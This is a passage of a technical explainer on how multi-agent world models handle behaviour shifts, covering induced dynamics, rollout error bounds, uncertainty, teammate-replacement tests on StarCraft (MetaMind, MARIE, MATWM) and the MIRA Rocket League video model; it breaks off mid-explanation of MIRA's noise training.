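# Predicting how a multi-agent environment will change in situations not seen in training

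## What a learned model of an environment predicts and how it goes out of date

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current one and the actions taken. A program that controls a robot arm can use one to predict where a cup would end up after each of several possible pushes, then carry out only the push with the best result. Control engineers have long estimated the equations of a machine from records of its inputs and outputs, which they call system identification, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) connects today's world models to that practice. World models range from predictors of a few physical quantities to models that generate video.

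Most environments outside the laboratory contain other agents. A car's position in five seconds depends on its steering, the road surface, and whether the driver alongside leaves a gap. A StarCraft player depends on teammates, a Go player on an opponent, and the course of an epidemic on how millions of people respond to it. A model that has learned to forecast such an environment has learned some of the habits of the people or programs in its training data. When those habits change, the forecast goes out of date, even if the physics of the road or the rules of the game stay the same. Researchers call any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on distribution shift. They call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training data did not cover it or made it very unlikely.

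### States, policies and joint actions

The usual mathematical description of a shared environment is the Markov game. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought it into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. A Markov game has a set of states, each of which describes the environment at one moment and contains everything relevant to what happens next. In state s, each agent i chooses an action a_i according to its policy π_i(a_i | s), which gives the probability of each action in that state. The actions of all the agents at one moment form the joint action. The transition function P(s' | s, joint action) gives the probability of each possible next state s'. A Markov game also has a reward function for every agent, but a forecast of the environment needs only the other parts.

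"Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the joint action. In practice an agent often sees only part of the state, such as one camera view, so its model has to rely on the history of what the agent has seen and done.

With these pieces one can write down the probability of any course of events. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general expression. For two agents, each step contributes the product

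P(s' | s, a_1, a_2) × π_1(a_1 | s) × π_2(a_2 | s).

Only P describes the physics or the rules, while the π terms describe how the agents behave. A record of past events reflects the product of all these terms, and a model trained on it can either learn the terms separately or learn some of them combined as a single product.

### Folding the other agents into the environment

Take the position of agent i, which sees the state, chooses its own action a_i and then sees the next state. It does not choose what the others do. Call their combined action b, and write π_others(b | s) for the probability that they choose it. For any particular b, the next state has probability P(s' | s, a_i, b). Averaging over everything the others might do gives

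P_i(s' | s, a_i) = Σ_b π_others(b | s) × P(s' | s, a_i, b).

This P_i, called the induced dynamics, describes the environment as agent i experiences it, with the other agents' policies included in the transition function. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that if those policies stay fixed during an episode, the induced environment gives agent i the same probabilities over its own histories, and the same expected reward, as the full game. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) concludes that single-agent methods suffice when the other agents do not learn. According to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), most existing world models represent other agents only as part of the environment.

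Now let the others switch to a new policy, π_new. The induced dynamics change by

Σ_b [π_new(b | s) − π_others(b | s)] × P(s' | s, a_i, b).

P is the same before and after, but the sum is generally nonzero whenever the others' actions affect the next state. Malenfant also bounds the size of the change. Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to any set of actions. Then the absolute changes in the probabilities in P_i add up to at most 2D. A small change in behaviour can therefore add only a limited error to a one-step forecast, while a large change can make the forecast badly wrong.

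The result holds for agents whose behaviour depends on the current state alone. If a driver refuses to yield because somebody cut in on her a minute ago, the state has to include her memory of that before the formula applies. Similarly, if agents learn during an episode, the state has to include what they have learned.

Researchers call this drift non-stationarity, and it occurs even in rock-paper-scissors. In the example in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one player starts to favour paper, the other learns to favour scissors, and the first then has a reason to change strategy again. Each player's environment keeps changing even though the rules stay the same. The standard proofs that single-agent learning converges no longer apply here, though *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that agents that ignore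 the problem sometimes perform satisfactorily in practice.

An experiment in Littman's original paper shows how badly a program can do against opponents it did not train against. Littman built a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. One program learned to play by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. The table had no entry for the opponent's action, so it reflected the opponent's habits only as an average. After a million steps of training against an opponent that moved at random, the program won 99.4% of its games against random play but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written opponent. Littman then froze the program and trained a challenger to beat it. Against this challenger, the program won none of some 5,500 games.

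He also tried a method called minimax-Q, which plans for the worst the opponent could do and whose table has an entry for every pair of own action and opponent's action. After the same training against random play, it won 48.1% against the hand-written opponent and 35.0% against its own challenger. Keeping the opponent's actions separate may not explain the whole result, because minimax-Q also assumes a hostile opponent and can randomise its moves. Q-learning settles on one action per state, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. These programs learned what to do and made no explicit forecasts, but the values in the Q-learning table were averages over the induced dynamics of one opponent, so they no longer applied when the opponent changed.

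### A merging car in a new town

Suppose a self-driving car is on a slip road and wants to join the motorway. Another car is level with it. If the car moves over, the other driver either yields, in which case the merge succeeds, or holds her position, in which case the merging car must drop back and stay on the slip road. In the training data, drivers yield 90% of the time. The induced probability of a successful merge is therefore

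0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The company then sends the car to a town where drivers yield 30% of the time. Cars brake and steer as they did before, so P has not changed. The true induced probability is now 0.3. A model that folds the drivers into the environment still predicts 0.9, because it has stored only the product and nothing in the new scene looks unusual. (D is 0.6 here. The chance of success falls by 0.6 and the chance of failure rises by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, so the change is as large as Malenfant's bound allows.)

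A model that keeps rules and behaviour apart has one number to re-estimate, the rate of yielding. How fast the estimate changes depends on how much weight the old value carries. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent a belief about an unknown rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and each yield adds one to a while each refusal adds one to b. Beta(9, 1) has a mean of 0.9 and the weight of ten past encounters. After ten encounters in the new town, with three yields, it becomes Beta(12, 8), which has a mean of 0.6. Beta(90, 10) also starts with a mean of 0.9 but has the weight of a hundred encounters, so the same evidence turns it into Beta(93, 17) and lowers the mean only to about 0.85.

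If drivers keep yielding 30% of the time, the lighter belief takes about 110 encounters to fall to 0.35, and the heavier one takes about 1,100. More training data from the old town slows the adjustment further. A real training set might hold 100,000 merges, and a model that simply added new encounters to those would still predict 0.89 after 1,000 new ones.

The problem comes from treating both towns as samples of the same rate. It is better to use old data to learn how much the rate varies between towns. If fifty towns all had rates between 0.85 and 0.95, a firm starting belief is reasonable in the fifty-first. If they ranged from 0.2 to 0.95, the model should start with a weak belief and revise it heavily after the first few encounters. In Zhu's definition of the problem, next-state probabilities depend on the state, the action and an environment e, which stays fixed during an episode but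 differs between places. The agent has to infer what it needs to know about e from its own history. Researchers call a model's performance in a new situation zero-shot if it has no data from there and few-shot if it has a little. In the merging example, the folded and separated models both make a zero-shot forecast of 0.9, and the separated model's advantage begins with the first encounter.

Several designs are meant to achieve this separation in large neural networks. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes splitting a world model's internal description of the situation into one part for the environment and one for the teammate, and training the teammate part to predict the teammate's next action. The paper reports no experiments. *MetaMind* (2026) argues for inferring the other agents' goals and beliefs as well.

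A model can separate changes in other agents' behavior from changes in the physical environment only if it has data on what those agents did. Suppose it records only whether merges succeed, and the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Drivers may now be yielding 72% of the time on a dry road, or they may still be yielding 90% of the time on an icy road where one merge in five fails even with a gap. In the first case, the model of the drivers needs correcting, and the success rate should stay near 0.72 on the first warm day if they keep yielding at that rate. In the second, the model of the road needs correcting, and the success rate should return to 0.9 when the ice melts.

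### Three kinds of novelty

The induced dynamics depend on the state, the rules P and the other agents' policies. Any one of these can be new while the other two stay familiar.

The car may reach a state it never visited in training, such as a slip road that ends in a building site. Cars obey the same physics there and drivers behave the same way, but the training data has no example that looks like it. Multi-agent environments have far more possible situations that training can miss than single-agent ones, because the number of joint actions multiplies with every agent. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10, or nearly ten million, joint actions in every state. No training set covers them all, and adding an eleventh agent makes the number five times larger.

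The rules or their parameters may change. Ice on the road, a new rule in a board game and a more infectious variant of a virus all alter P. The state can look ordinary when this happens. A control parameter is a quantity, such as an infection rate, that is fixed or changes slowly and sets how the whole system behaves. Some systems have a tipping point, a value of that parameter at which their long-run behaviour changes qualitatively.

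Alternatively, the other agents may behave differently, as in the new town. P is then still accurate, but the estimate of π_others needs replacing. After a change of rules, the drivers' habits may carry over, but the model of the physics needs new data. A model retrained from scratch will eventually recover in either case, but it has to relearn much of what it had already learned.

Real cases tend to mix these. Suppose the slip road leaves room for three attempts, and each driver decides independently. In the old town, a car is refused three times in a row about once in a thousand merges (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In the new town, this happens about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). The change in drivers' behaviour therefore regularly leaves the car stationary at the end of the slip road with traffic passing at full speed, a situation it almost never faced before. Re-estimating the probability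 of refusal corrects the forecast of the next attempt, but doesn't provide the missing data on starting from a standstill.

A model cannot work out from its training data alone what will happen in a state that the data do not contain. Suppose one model of the drivers has them yield 90% of the time at any speed, and another has them yield 90% of the time below 100 km/h and never above it. At 120 km/h, the first model predicts a 0.9 probability of yielding and the second predicts 0. But if every recorded merge took place below 100 km/h, both models give every record the same probability. No measure of fit can then distinguish between them, and more records from the same range of speeds would not help.

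A trained model's output at 120 km/h therefore depends on the form of the model, how the training procedure breaks ties, or an assumption someone built in deliberately, and not on the data alone. Such assumptions can be very good. If the yield rate is known to change by at most 0.01 per km/h, a rate of 0.9 at 100 km/h implies a rate of at least 0.7 at 120 km/h. Physics often justifies this kind of reasoning, as do the symmetries of a game. People's behaviour justifies it less often, and a system with a tipping point can violate the assumption that small causes have small effects.

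### How errors grow in a rollout

Planning usually requires a forecast of more than one step. A model can produce one with a rollout, in which it predicts the next state, then uses that prediction to predict the state after it, and so on. Any error in the first prediction becomes part of the input to the second.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, set out the standard argument for how far this can go. Suppose that a single prediction from a given state is off by at most e. Suppose also that one step of the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L (the Lipschitz constant). After t steps the rollout has drifted a distance E_t from the truth. The next prediction then suffers from two things. The model makes a fresh error of at most e. And it starts from the wrong place, which the dynamics turn into an error of at most L ×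 E_t. Hence

E_(t+1) ≤ e + L × E_t.

The rollout starts at the true state, so E_0 = 0. This gives E_1 ≤ e, then E_2 ≤ e(1 + L), then E_3 ≤ e(1 + L + L^2), and after T steps

E_T ≤ e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply e × T when L is exactly 1.

If e = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is about 11.6 with L = 1.1, more than a thousand times the one-step error. With L = 0.9 it is about 0.1, and it stays below 0.1 however long the rollout runs, because each step shrinks the errors carried over from earlier steps. When L is above 1, longer rollouts cancel the benefit of a more accurate model. Halving e halves the bound, but with L = 1.1 the bound returns to its earlier value after about seven more steps.

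The bound is an upper limit, and actual errors can be much smaller. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives an earlier version that covers stochastic environments by measuring the distance between probability distributions. It also shows that the bound is exact when the dynamics are linear and deterministic. The bound holds only if the one-step error stays below e at the states the rollout visits, a condition that *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states in its own version of the proof. Engineers normally measure e on data that resemble the training set, so once a rollout drifts away from such states, the measured e no longer applies and the bound gives no guarantee.

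Other agents make this harder because the derivation assumes a fixed sequence of actions, but other drivers react to what they see. If they are part of the environment, their reactions are part of L. Suppose a driver yields when the gap in front of her is longer than ten metres and closes it otherwise. If the gap is really 9.9 metres but the rollout puts it at 10.2, the rollout predicts a successful merge. In fact she closes the gap, so an error of thirty centimetres changes the whole sequence of events. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies environments made of many connected parts, including agents, and finds that the pattern of connections can amplify rollout error.

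Measurements on single simulated bodies show how error grows and how unfamiliar actions affect it. Li and colleagues compared two models of a walking humanoid. One had learned from sequences of at most three steps. The other had learned to predict the state up to 100 steps ahead from the starting state and the full list of actions, without predicting the states in between. Both learned from the movements of a skilled controller with short random stretches mixed in. Li and colleagues tested both models on more movements of this kind and then on purely random ones. The figures are mean squared errors on a normalised scale.

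| Steps ahead | Short-range training, familiar actions | Short-range training, random actions | Long-range training, familiar actions | Long-range training, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

On familiar movements, long-range training nearly stops error from growing as the model predicts further ahead, though it makes single-step predictions somewhat less accurate. On random movements, the same model still beats its rival from 16 steps onwards, but its error at 100 steps is more than double its error on familiar movements. Long-range training therefore largely fixes compounding error but only partly fixes distribution shift, even when the model is given the correct future actions, as it was in this test. In a shared environment, nobody can supply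 the other agents' future actions, so the model has to predict them or absorb them as average habits, which means it is again learning the induced dynamics.

A planner can make matters worse because it searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan's predicted result can be excellent only because the model is wrong about it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. In the merging example, a planner with the outdated model will choose to wait for the last possible gap, since the model predicts a 90% chance of getting in.

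### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing knowledge

Someone who knew that the yield rate in the new town was exactly 0.3 still could not tell whether the next driver would yield. This uncertainty is due to chance, and more encounters do not reduce it. Statisticians call it aleatoric. A newcomer who does not know the rate also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and every encounter helps to reduce it. Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the model can observe. If drivers who are about to yield first ease off the accelerator, a model with a good enough camera can predict some of what looks like chance to a model without one.

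The distinction hardly matters for a single merge, where only the average counts, but it matters a lot over many merges. Under the earlier belief, Beta(12, 8), the estimated chance that a driver yields is 0.6. A forecaster who treats 0.6 as the known rate will predict that 60 of the next 100 drivers yield, give or take 5 (one standard deviation). A forecaster who allows for the rate being estimated from little data will also predict 60, but give or take 12. If the rate is really 0.3, the likely outcome is about 30, which is six of the first forecaster's standard deviations below 60 and about two and a half of the second's. Chance variation partly cancels out over a hundred encounters, but an error in the estimated rate shifts the predictions for all hundred in the same direction. The same thing happens within a rollout, where one mistaken belief about the other agents affects every step.

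A common way to measure gaps in a neural network's knowledge is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. The models should agree where data are plentiful, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats disagreement as a warning that they may be extrapolating. This can work for states the models never visited, such as the slip road that ends in a building site, but models with the same built-in assumptions may all make the same wrong prediction.

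Disagreement among the models gives no warning in the new town. The slip road there looks like thousands the models were trained on, so they all predict the old town's yield rate of 0.9. A change in how other agents behave, or in rules that leave no visible trace, can be detected only by comparing predictions with outcomes. That comparison can reveal a change quickly. If the yield rate were still 0.9, the chance of three or fewer yields in ten encounters would be about nine in a million.

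## StarCraft: a model of the team when one teammate is replaced

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight with them. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of test maps for cooperating programs, keeps only the fighting. Each unit in one army has its own learning agent, which sees only the area around the unit and can't send messages. The game's built-in AI commands the other army. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes the tactics that some of the maps require. On 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers have to lure five zealots into a chase while staying out of reach. On corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 zerglings can't surround them.

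*MetaMind*, a preprint from March 2026, uses SMAC to test how well a trained team copes with an unfamiliar teammate. For each map, the researchers trained a population of agents in separate runs. They then replaced one randomly chosen member of a trained team with an agent from that population and gave the new team a small amount of further play to adjust. StarCraft's rules stay the same, so only the induced dynamics change. The newcomer has the harder task because all its teammates are unfamiliar. On 8m, where eight marines fight together, it has to adjust to seven new teammates, while the others each adjust to one.

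Replacing a teammate can hurt a team's performance even when every agent is competent. SMAC teams often win by concentrating their fire, so that enemies die one at a time. Suppose one team has learned to attack the leftmost enemy first, and the newcomer comes from a team that attacked the rightmost first. Either habit works well when the whole team shares it, but the mixed team splits its fire.

A team can also easily memorise its moves in SMAC, because each map has fixed unit types and starting positions. Ellis and colleagues trained "blind" agents that saw only the time step and their own identification number. With MAPPO, a standard learning algorithm, these agents did as well as agents that could observe the game on several maps, including 2s3z and 1c3s5z. At least one of the two algorithms they tried found a good blind policy on all but four SMAC maps, one of which was corridor. A trained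 SMAC team may therefore consist partly of memorised sequences timed to fit each other. Replacing a teammate adds some of the unpredictability that the maps lack, but the team can also lose after a swap simply because two memorised sequences don't fit. SMACv2, their proposed replacement for SMAC, randomises the team and the starting positions in every episode, which makes memorised sequences useless.

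### How MetaMind models a teammate

Each MetaMind agent has a forward model based on TD-MPC2, an existing method for single agents. An encoder turns the agent's observation into a "belief", a list of numbers that summarises the situation in light of the agent's goal. The goal is also a learned list of numbers. The model predicts the next belief and the reward from the current belief, the action and the goal. To choose an action, the agent samples many sequences of actions, scores each with a rollout, shifts its sampling towards the better ones and repeats. It carries out only the first action of the plan, then plans again.

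One inverse model estimates the agent's goal from its past actions, and a second estimates its belief from the current action and the estimated goal. The agent's own records contain its actual goal and belief at every step, so both models can be trained on these without manual labeling.

Inferring an agent's belief and goal from its actions is ambiguous. A marine may hold its fire because it sees no enemy or because its weapon is recharging. MetaMind therefore adds a check called self-reflection, which feeds the inferred belief and goal into the agent's own policy and penalises the inverse models if the policy produces a different action. This rules out beliefs that would not have led to the observed action, but it can't distinguish between the marine's two possible reasons, since both lead to the same action.

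The agent then applies the same inverse models to its teammates' actions to estimate what goal and belief would have led the agent itself to act as each teammate did. From that estimate, it uses its own forward model and policy to predict the teammate's next belief and action. Like the models discussed in the previous section, MetaMind learns the other agents' behaviour separately from the rules, but it uses the agent's own policy as its model of theirs.

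Finally, another network pools the estimates for all the teammates into a single "collective belief" for planning. The order of the teammates doesn't affect the result. Training this network to match the belief that the agent actually forms at the next step teaches it what the teammates' states imply for the agent's own situation.

After a teammate is replaced, MetaMind adjusts the inverse model, which infers a belief from the newcomer's current action. The forward model stays fixed and predicts the next belief. Training moves this prediction towards the belief that a slowly updated copy of the inverse model infers from the newcomer's next action. Because both beliefs come from the observer's own networks, training can make the inferred beliefs consistent over time without making them correct.

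### When actions reveal a goal

*MetaMind* proves that an observer can identify a partner's goal under certain conditions. Suppose the goal is on a known list. For every candidate goal g, the observer uses each of the partner's actions to predict the next one. Let r(g) be the list of prediction errors for g over H observed actions, and |r(g)| their overall size. The observer picks the goal with the smallest |r(g)|.

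Even the true goal g* leaves some errors, because the partner is not a copy of the observer. The partner may have a different policy or a different model of the dynamics, and the observer may misjudge its belief. The proof combines these differences into a number δ, with |r(g*)| ≤ δ. Let γ be the smallest distance between r(g*) and r(g) for any wrong goal g. For every wrong goal,

|r(g)| ≥ |r(g) − r(g*)| − |r(g*)| ≥ γ − δ.

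If δ < γ/2, the right-hand side is greater than δ, so every wrong goal fits worse than the true one. The method therefore works when the partner differs from the observer by less than half the margin that separates the goals.

A second theorem says how long the observer has to watch. It is enough that

H ≥ 1 + m(⌊L⌋ + 1), with L = (4δ / (ρ√β))^2.

Here ρ is the smallest distance between two goals on the list, β measures how much any m consecutive steps reveal about the goal, and ⌊L⌋ is L rounded down. The proof also assumes that the networks respond smoothly to small changes and that the candidate goals lie close to the true one.

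Watching longer helps with a partner that starts oddly and then behaves normally, but not with one that stays equally different throughout. The margin that the theorem guarantees grows roughly with the square root of H, but so does δ for such a partner, because δ is the square root of a sum of squared differences over all the observed steps. If the partner differs by the same amount c at every step, then δ = c√(H − 1), and the condition is about c < ρ√β / (4√m), however long the observer watches. The theorem gives no guarantee for a partner that stays different by more than this amount.

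Most SMAC maps also barely test goal identification. Of the 12 maps for which *MetaMind* lists goals, nine have a single goal category. The other three have one category per type of unit (two on 2s3z, and three each on 1c3s5z and MMM). On a map with one goal, only beliefs remain to be inferred, and the theorems do not guarantee that the inferred beliefs are right. A version of MetaMind trained on many maps at once had to choose among 17 goals, and it needed 12.3 steps on average to identify one, compared with 5.3 for versions trained on one map.

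### Win rates before and after the swap

*MetaMind* compares its method with two other multi-agent world models. The first, MARIE, from *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), predicts each agent's next observation from that agent's own history and a summary of what all the agents saw and did. The summary is available during training but not during play. The second, which *MetaMind* calls DCWMC, is from *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025). In this decentralised model, no agent can access another's internal state, even in training, and the agents learn to exchange messages instead.

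The table gives win rates before any teammate is replaced, in percent with standard deviations. The agents trained for 100,000 steps on most maps, 200,000 on 3s_vs_5z and 2c_vs_64zg, and 400,000 on corridor. The last column gives the results MARIE's developers reported for the same numbers of steps, as medians of four runs.

| Map | MetaMind | DCWMC | MARIE, as tested for *MetaMind* | MARIE, as first reported |
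|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 91.7 ± 6.2 | 75.1 ± 10.3 | 93.1 ± 3.3 | 100.0 ± 7.9 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 93.2 ± 5.4 | 80.4 ± 9.2 | 96.1 ± 7.5 | 100.0 ± 7.1 |
| 3m | 95.5 ± 3.1 | 72.1 ± 10.7 | 96.2 ± 1.1 | 99.5 ± 0.4 |
| 8m | 89.1 ± 7.7 | 70.5 ± 12.8 | 84.1 ± 7.2 | 89.1 ± 3.9 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 95.1 ± 2.1 | 63.4 ± 9.0 | 97.3 ± 1.9 | 99.5 ± 1.5 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 77.3 ± 9.3 | 41.3 ± 17.2 | 71.2 ± 8.5 | 63.6 ± 24.9 |
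| 3s_vs_5z | 80.4 ± 7.3 | 46.1 ± 12.3 | 72.4 ± 13.2 | 88.6 ± 38.8 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 29.8 ± 11.2 | 9.5 ± 4.5 | 23.5 ± 15.1 | 23.6 ± 14.3 |
| so_many_baneling | 92.7 ± 5.1 | 54.7 ± 18.9 | 91.8 ± 6.8 | 97.7 ± 5.9 |
| corridor | 76.8 ± 14.2 | 41.2 ± 15.7 | 72.5 ± 16.1 | 47.1 ± 32.2 |
| 2s3z | 84.6 ± 6.7 | 54.8 ± 11.3 | 82.3 ± 8.5 | 81.8 ± 9.3 |
| 1c3s5z | 87.6 ± 8.3 | 58.6 ± 29.2 | 85.0 ± 9.4 | 84.1 ± 9.4 |
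| MMM | 85.7 ± 3.6 | 68.1 ± 10.3 | 83.2 ± 7.1 | 25.0 ± 3.4 |

*MetaMind* claims a win rate 54% higher than that of existing decentralised world models. DCWMC is the only such model in the comparison. In the paper's table, MetaMind's win rate averages 83.0% over the 13 maps and DCWMC's averages 56.6%, a difference of 26 percentage points, or 47% in relative terms. The difference is still large, but DCWMC is a weak baseline for SMAC because Nomura and colleagues designed it for two agents and tested it on a task in which the pair draws a curve together.

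MARIE averages 80.7% in the same tests and beats MetaMind on four maps. Their averages differ by only about two points, much less than MARIE's results differ between papers. On MMM, MARIE won 83.2% of games in the *MetaMind* tests but only 25.0% in those of Zhang and colleagues. On 3s_vs_5z, MARIE's original result of 88.6% is higher than both its result in the *MetaMind* tests and MetaMind's 80.4%. These results give little evidence that either method is better in ordinary play.

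After the swap, the methods differ a great deal. *MetaMind* reports the median win rate on each of eight maps, and these medians average 62.7% for MetaMind and 25.9% for MARIE, a difference of 37 percentage points and the source of the claimed 2.4-fold gain. At the 25th percentile the averages are 59.4% and 23.0%, so even MetaMind's less successful mixed teams mostly won more games than they lost. DCWMC's coordination collapsed because the newcomer and the rest of the team had learned different message codes.

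### A stranger from the same training method

The new teammate in these tests came from another run of the same method, on the same map and with the same kind of planner. It therefore probably met the theorem's condition that partners' policies and models resemble the observer's. A human player, a hand-written program or an agent trained with a different algorithm would be a harder test.

Suppose a MetaMind agent retreats when it believes it is outnumbered, while a scripted marine retreats whenever its health falls below half. The agent sees the marine retreat and infers that the marine believes it is outnumbered. This inference passes the self-reflection check, because the agent would also have retreated with that belief. The agent then predicts that the marine will return once the extra enemies have gone. But the marine's health does not recover, so it never returns. Watching longer doesn't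 help here, because the difference between the two policies persists.

Separate runs of MetaMind may also end up more alike than separate runs of MARIE. A MetaMind newcomer would then disturb its new team less, whether or not the other agents could infer its beliefs. One could check this by measuring how similarly agents from different runs behave in the same situations, or by placing the same newcomer in teams trained by each method.

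A win rate is also an indirect measure of forecasting. MetaMind agents use their world model to plan at every step of a game, while MARIE agents use theirs only in training, when their policies learn from its rollouts. A MARIE team may therefore lose with a new teammate because its policies suit the old one, even if its world model could forecast the newcomer's effects quite well. That model takes every agent's action as an input, so it isn't necessarily wrong when one agent's habits change.

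Zhang and colleagues measured forecast error on 3s_vs_5z, where MARIE's rollouts drifted from the truth more slowly than those of MAMBA, an earlier multi-agent world model. The test pooled ten games from each method's final team, so a model could also be tested on games played by the other method's team. But none of these teams had a member replaced, and a pooled error does not show how much less accurate a model is with unfamiliar players. A direct test would record a new teammate's actions after a swap and score each model's predictions of them, before and after adjustment.

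*MetaMind* attributes its advantage to using the inverse models on other agents, the self-reflection check and the collective belief. Its experiments don't remove these components one at a time, and the two methods also differ in whether they plan during play. The results therefore show only that the method as a whole does much better than the other with a partner from another run. The limitations listed in the preprint include partners that the observer can't see, and adversarial or only weakly cooperative settings, where agents may not share a task or a known list of goals. The first limitation matters less in SMAC, since Ellis and colleagues found that its units see far enough to share most of the relevant information.

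### Other ways to predict an unfamiliar partner

An agent can learn to predict its teammates' behaviour without assuming that they resemble it. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) describes a system called MATWM, in which a separate network predicts each teammate's action from what the agent itself has seen so far. The network learns from the actions that teammates actually took during training, and the agent's policy receives its predictions as part of its input. With only 50,000 steps of training on nine SMAC maps and 200,000 on three harder ones, MATWM won 61.1% of games on average, compared with 57.1% for MARIE.

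The teammate predictor matters most where many units have to act together. Without it, MATWM's win rate fell from 65% to zero on 8m and from 74% to zero on so_many_baneling. On 3m, with three marines, it fell only from 83% to 65%. In Cooperative Pong, a two-player game, MATWM scored slightly better without the predictor. Deihim and colleagues suspect that a player mainly needs to follow the ball, and that predictions about the other paddle are a distraction.

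MATWM also trains its world model more often on recent experience, with weights that fall exponentially with age. Suppose the weight halves every 1,000 steps and a teammate changes after 50,000 steps. After 1,000 steps with the new teammate, half of the training sample comes from play with that teammate. With equal weights, the share would be about 2%. The drawback is that the model also trains less on older data about the rules, which are still correct. Even so, in the experiments, switching to equal weights lowered the win rate on 8m from 65% to 52%.

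In all these experiments the teammates learned together, so MATWM had to adapt to gradual changes in their behavior but never to a new teammate. Even so, its performance sometimes dipped during training. Deihim and colleagues suggest that the world model had temporarily fallen behind the agents' changing policies. Replacing a teammate would make the world model outdated all at once, and the teammate predictor would keep predicting the old teammate's behavior until it had enough data from the new one.

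Training with many different partners is meant to prepare an agent for an unfamiliar teammate. If some of its teams attack from the left and others from the right, the agent can learn to watch which way a newcomer turns. It would have no reason to learn this from playing with a single team. How much this training helps depends on how varied the partners are. Partners from fifty runs of one algorithm may all share a habit, such as never retreating, which leaves the agent with no experience of a partner that retreats. *MetaMind* used its population of agents to supply newcomers for the test, which is different from training each agent with a variety of partners.

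Hypothetical Minds, which Cross and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to propose hypotheses about another agent's strategy and tests them against what the agent does. Such tests can take only a few observations. Suppose a newcomer prefers to fire either at the nearest enemy or at the weakest. When these are different enemies, it fires at the one it prefers 90% of the time and at the other 10% of the time. An observer starts out 99% sure that the newcomer prefers the nearest enemy. Each shot at the weakest enemy instead multiplies the odds that it prefers the weakest by nine. After three such shots, those odds have gone from 99 to 1 against to about 7 to 1 in favour.

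The calculation works only if the newcomer's real rule is among the hypotheses. If the newcomer fires at whichever enemy threatens its neighbour, some shots will fit one hypothesis and some the other, and the observer will settle on whichever fits better. MetaMind's fixed list of goals has the same weakness, and the paper leaves goals outside the list to future work. A language model can write a new hypothesis when the old ones keep failing, but it still has to generate the right one, and the newcomer has to do something that distinguishes that hypothesis from the others.

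## Rocket League: a video model trained on bots and played by people

A StarCraft agent with a new teammate has to predict what that teammate will do. A world model that receives every player's actions as input has to predict only their consequences. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model for Rocket League, a video game in which rocket-powered cars try to knock a ball into the other team's goal. General Intuition, Epic Games and the research laboratory Kyutai released it in July 2026, with a demo that people can play in a browser. The model uses recent frames and the players' key presses to generate video of a two-against-two match, at 20 frames a second for each of the four players, without a game engine.

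Bots played every match in MIRA's training data, but people play the demo. This changes the policies but not the transition function, because the rules of the game are the same. The demo therefore tests whether a model that receives the joint action still works when the players change.

### Ten thousand hours of one bot

Separate copies of Nexto, the strongest publicly available Rocket League bot, controlled the four cars in all 82,983 training matches. The matches took place in three arenas and total about 10,000 hours. For each car, the training data contain the video from its camera and a record of which of nine keys were down in each frame. Hu and colleagues also recorded the exact positions and speeds of the cars and the ball, but used these only to evaluate the model.

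MIRA doesn't predict pixels directly. A fixed, pretrained image network called DINOv3 and a small learned layer turn the video into compressed frames, ten per second, with about 192 times fewer numbers than the original. Let z_t be the compressed frames of all four players at step t, and a_t the keys they press. A network with five billion parameters learns the distribution

p(z_(t+1) | z_t, z_(t−1), …, a_t, a_(t−1), …),

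and a decoder turns its predictions back into video. In the demo, the network looks back over 20 steps, or two seconds.

The model estimates the transition function, using the recent past in place of the state, so in principle its predictions don't depend on whether a bot or a person pressed the keys. But the bot Nexto never sits still in a goal and rarely lets the ball come to rest, so the training data contain few or no examples of either.

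MIRA can also run without some of the players' keys. During training, Hu and colleagues randomly replaced a player's keys with a marker for "absent", so the network had to predict that car's behaviour from the video. Someone playing the demo alone can therefore share the pitch with three cars that the model controls. These cars play plausibly, but MIRA learned their behaviour from Nexto. It has learned induced dynamics for them, so if a human player's keys were missing, it would predict that player's car as if a bot were driving it.

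### How training on noisy frames limits drift

MIRA produces each frame by starting from random noise and removing it in a few steps. To train the network, Hu and colleagues take a real compressed frame z, draw random noise n of the same size and mix the two:

x = τz + (1 − τ)n,

where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network receives x and τ and learns to predict z − n, the direction that leads from the noise to the frame.

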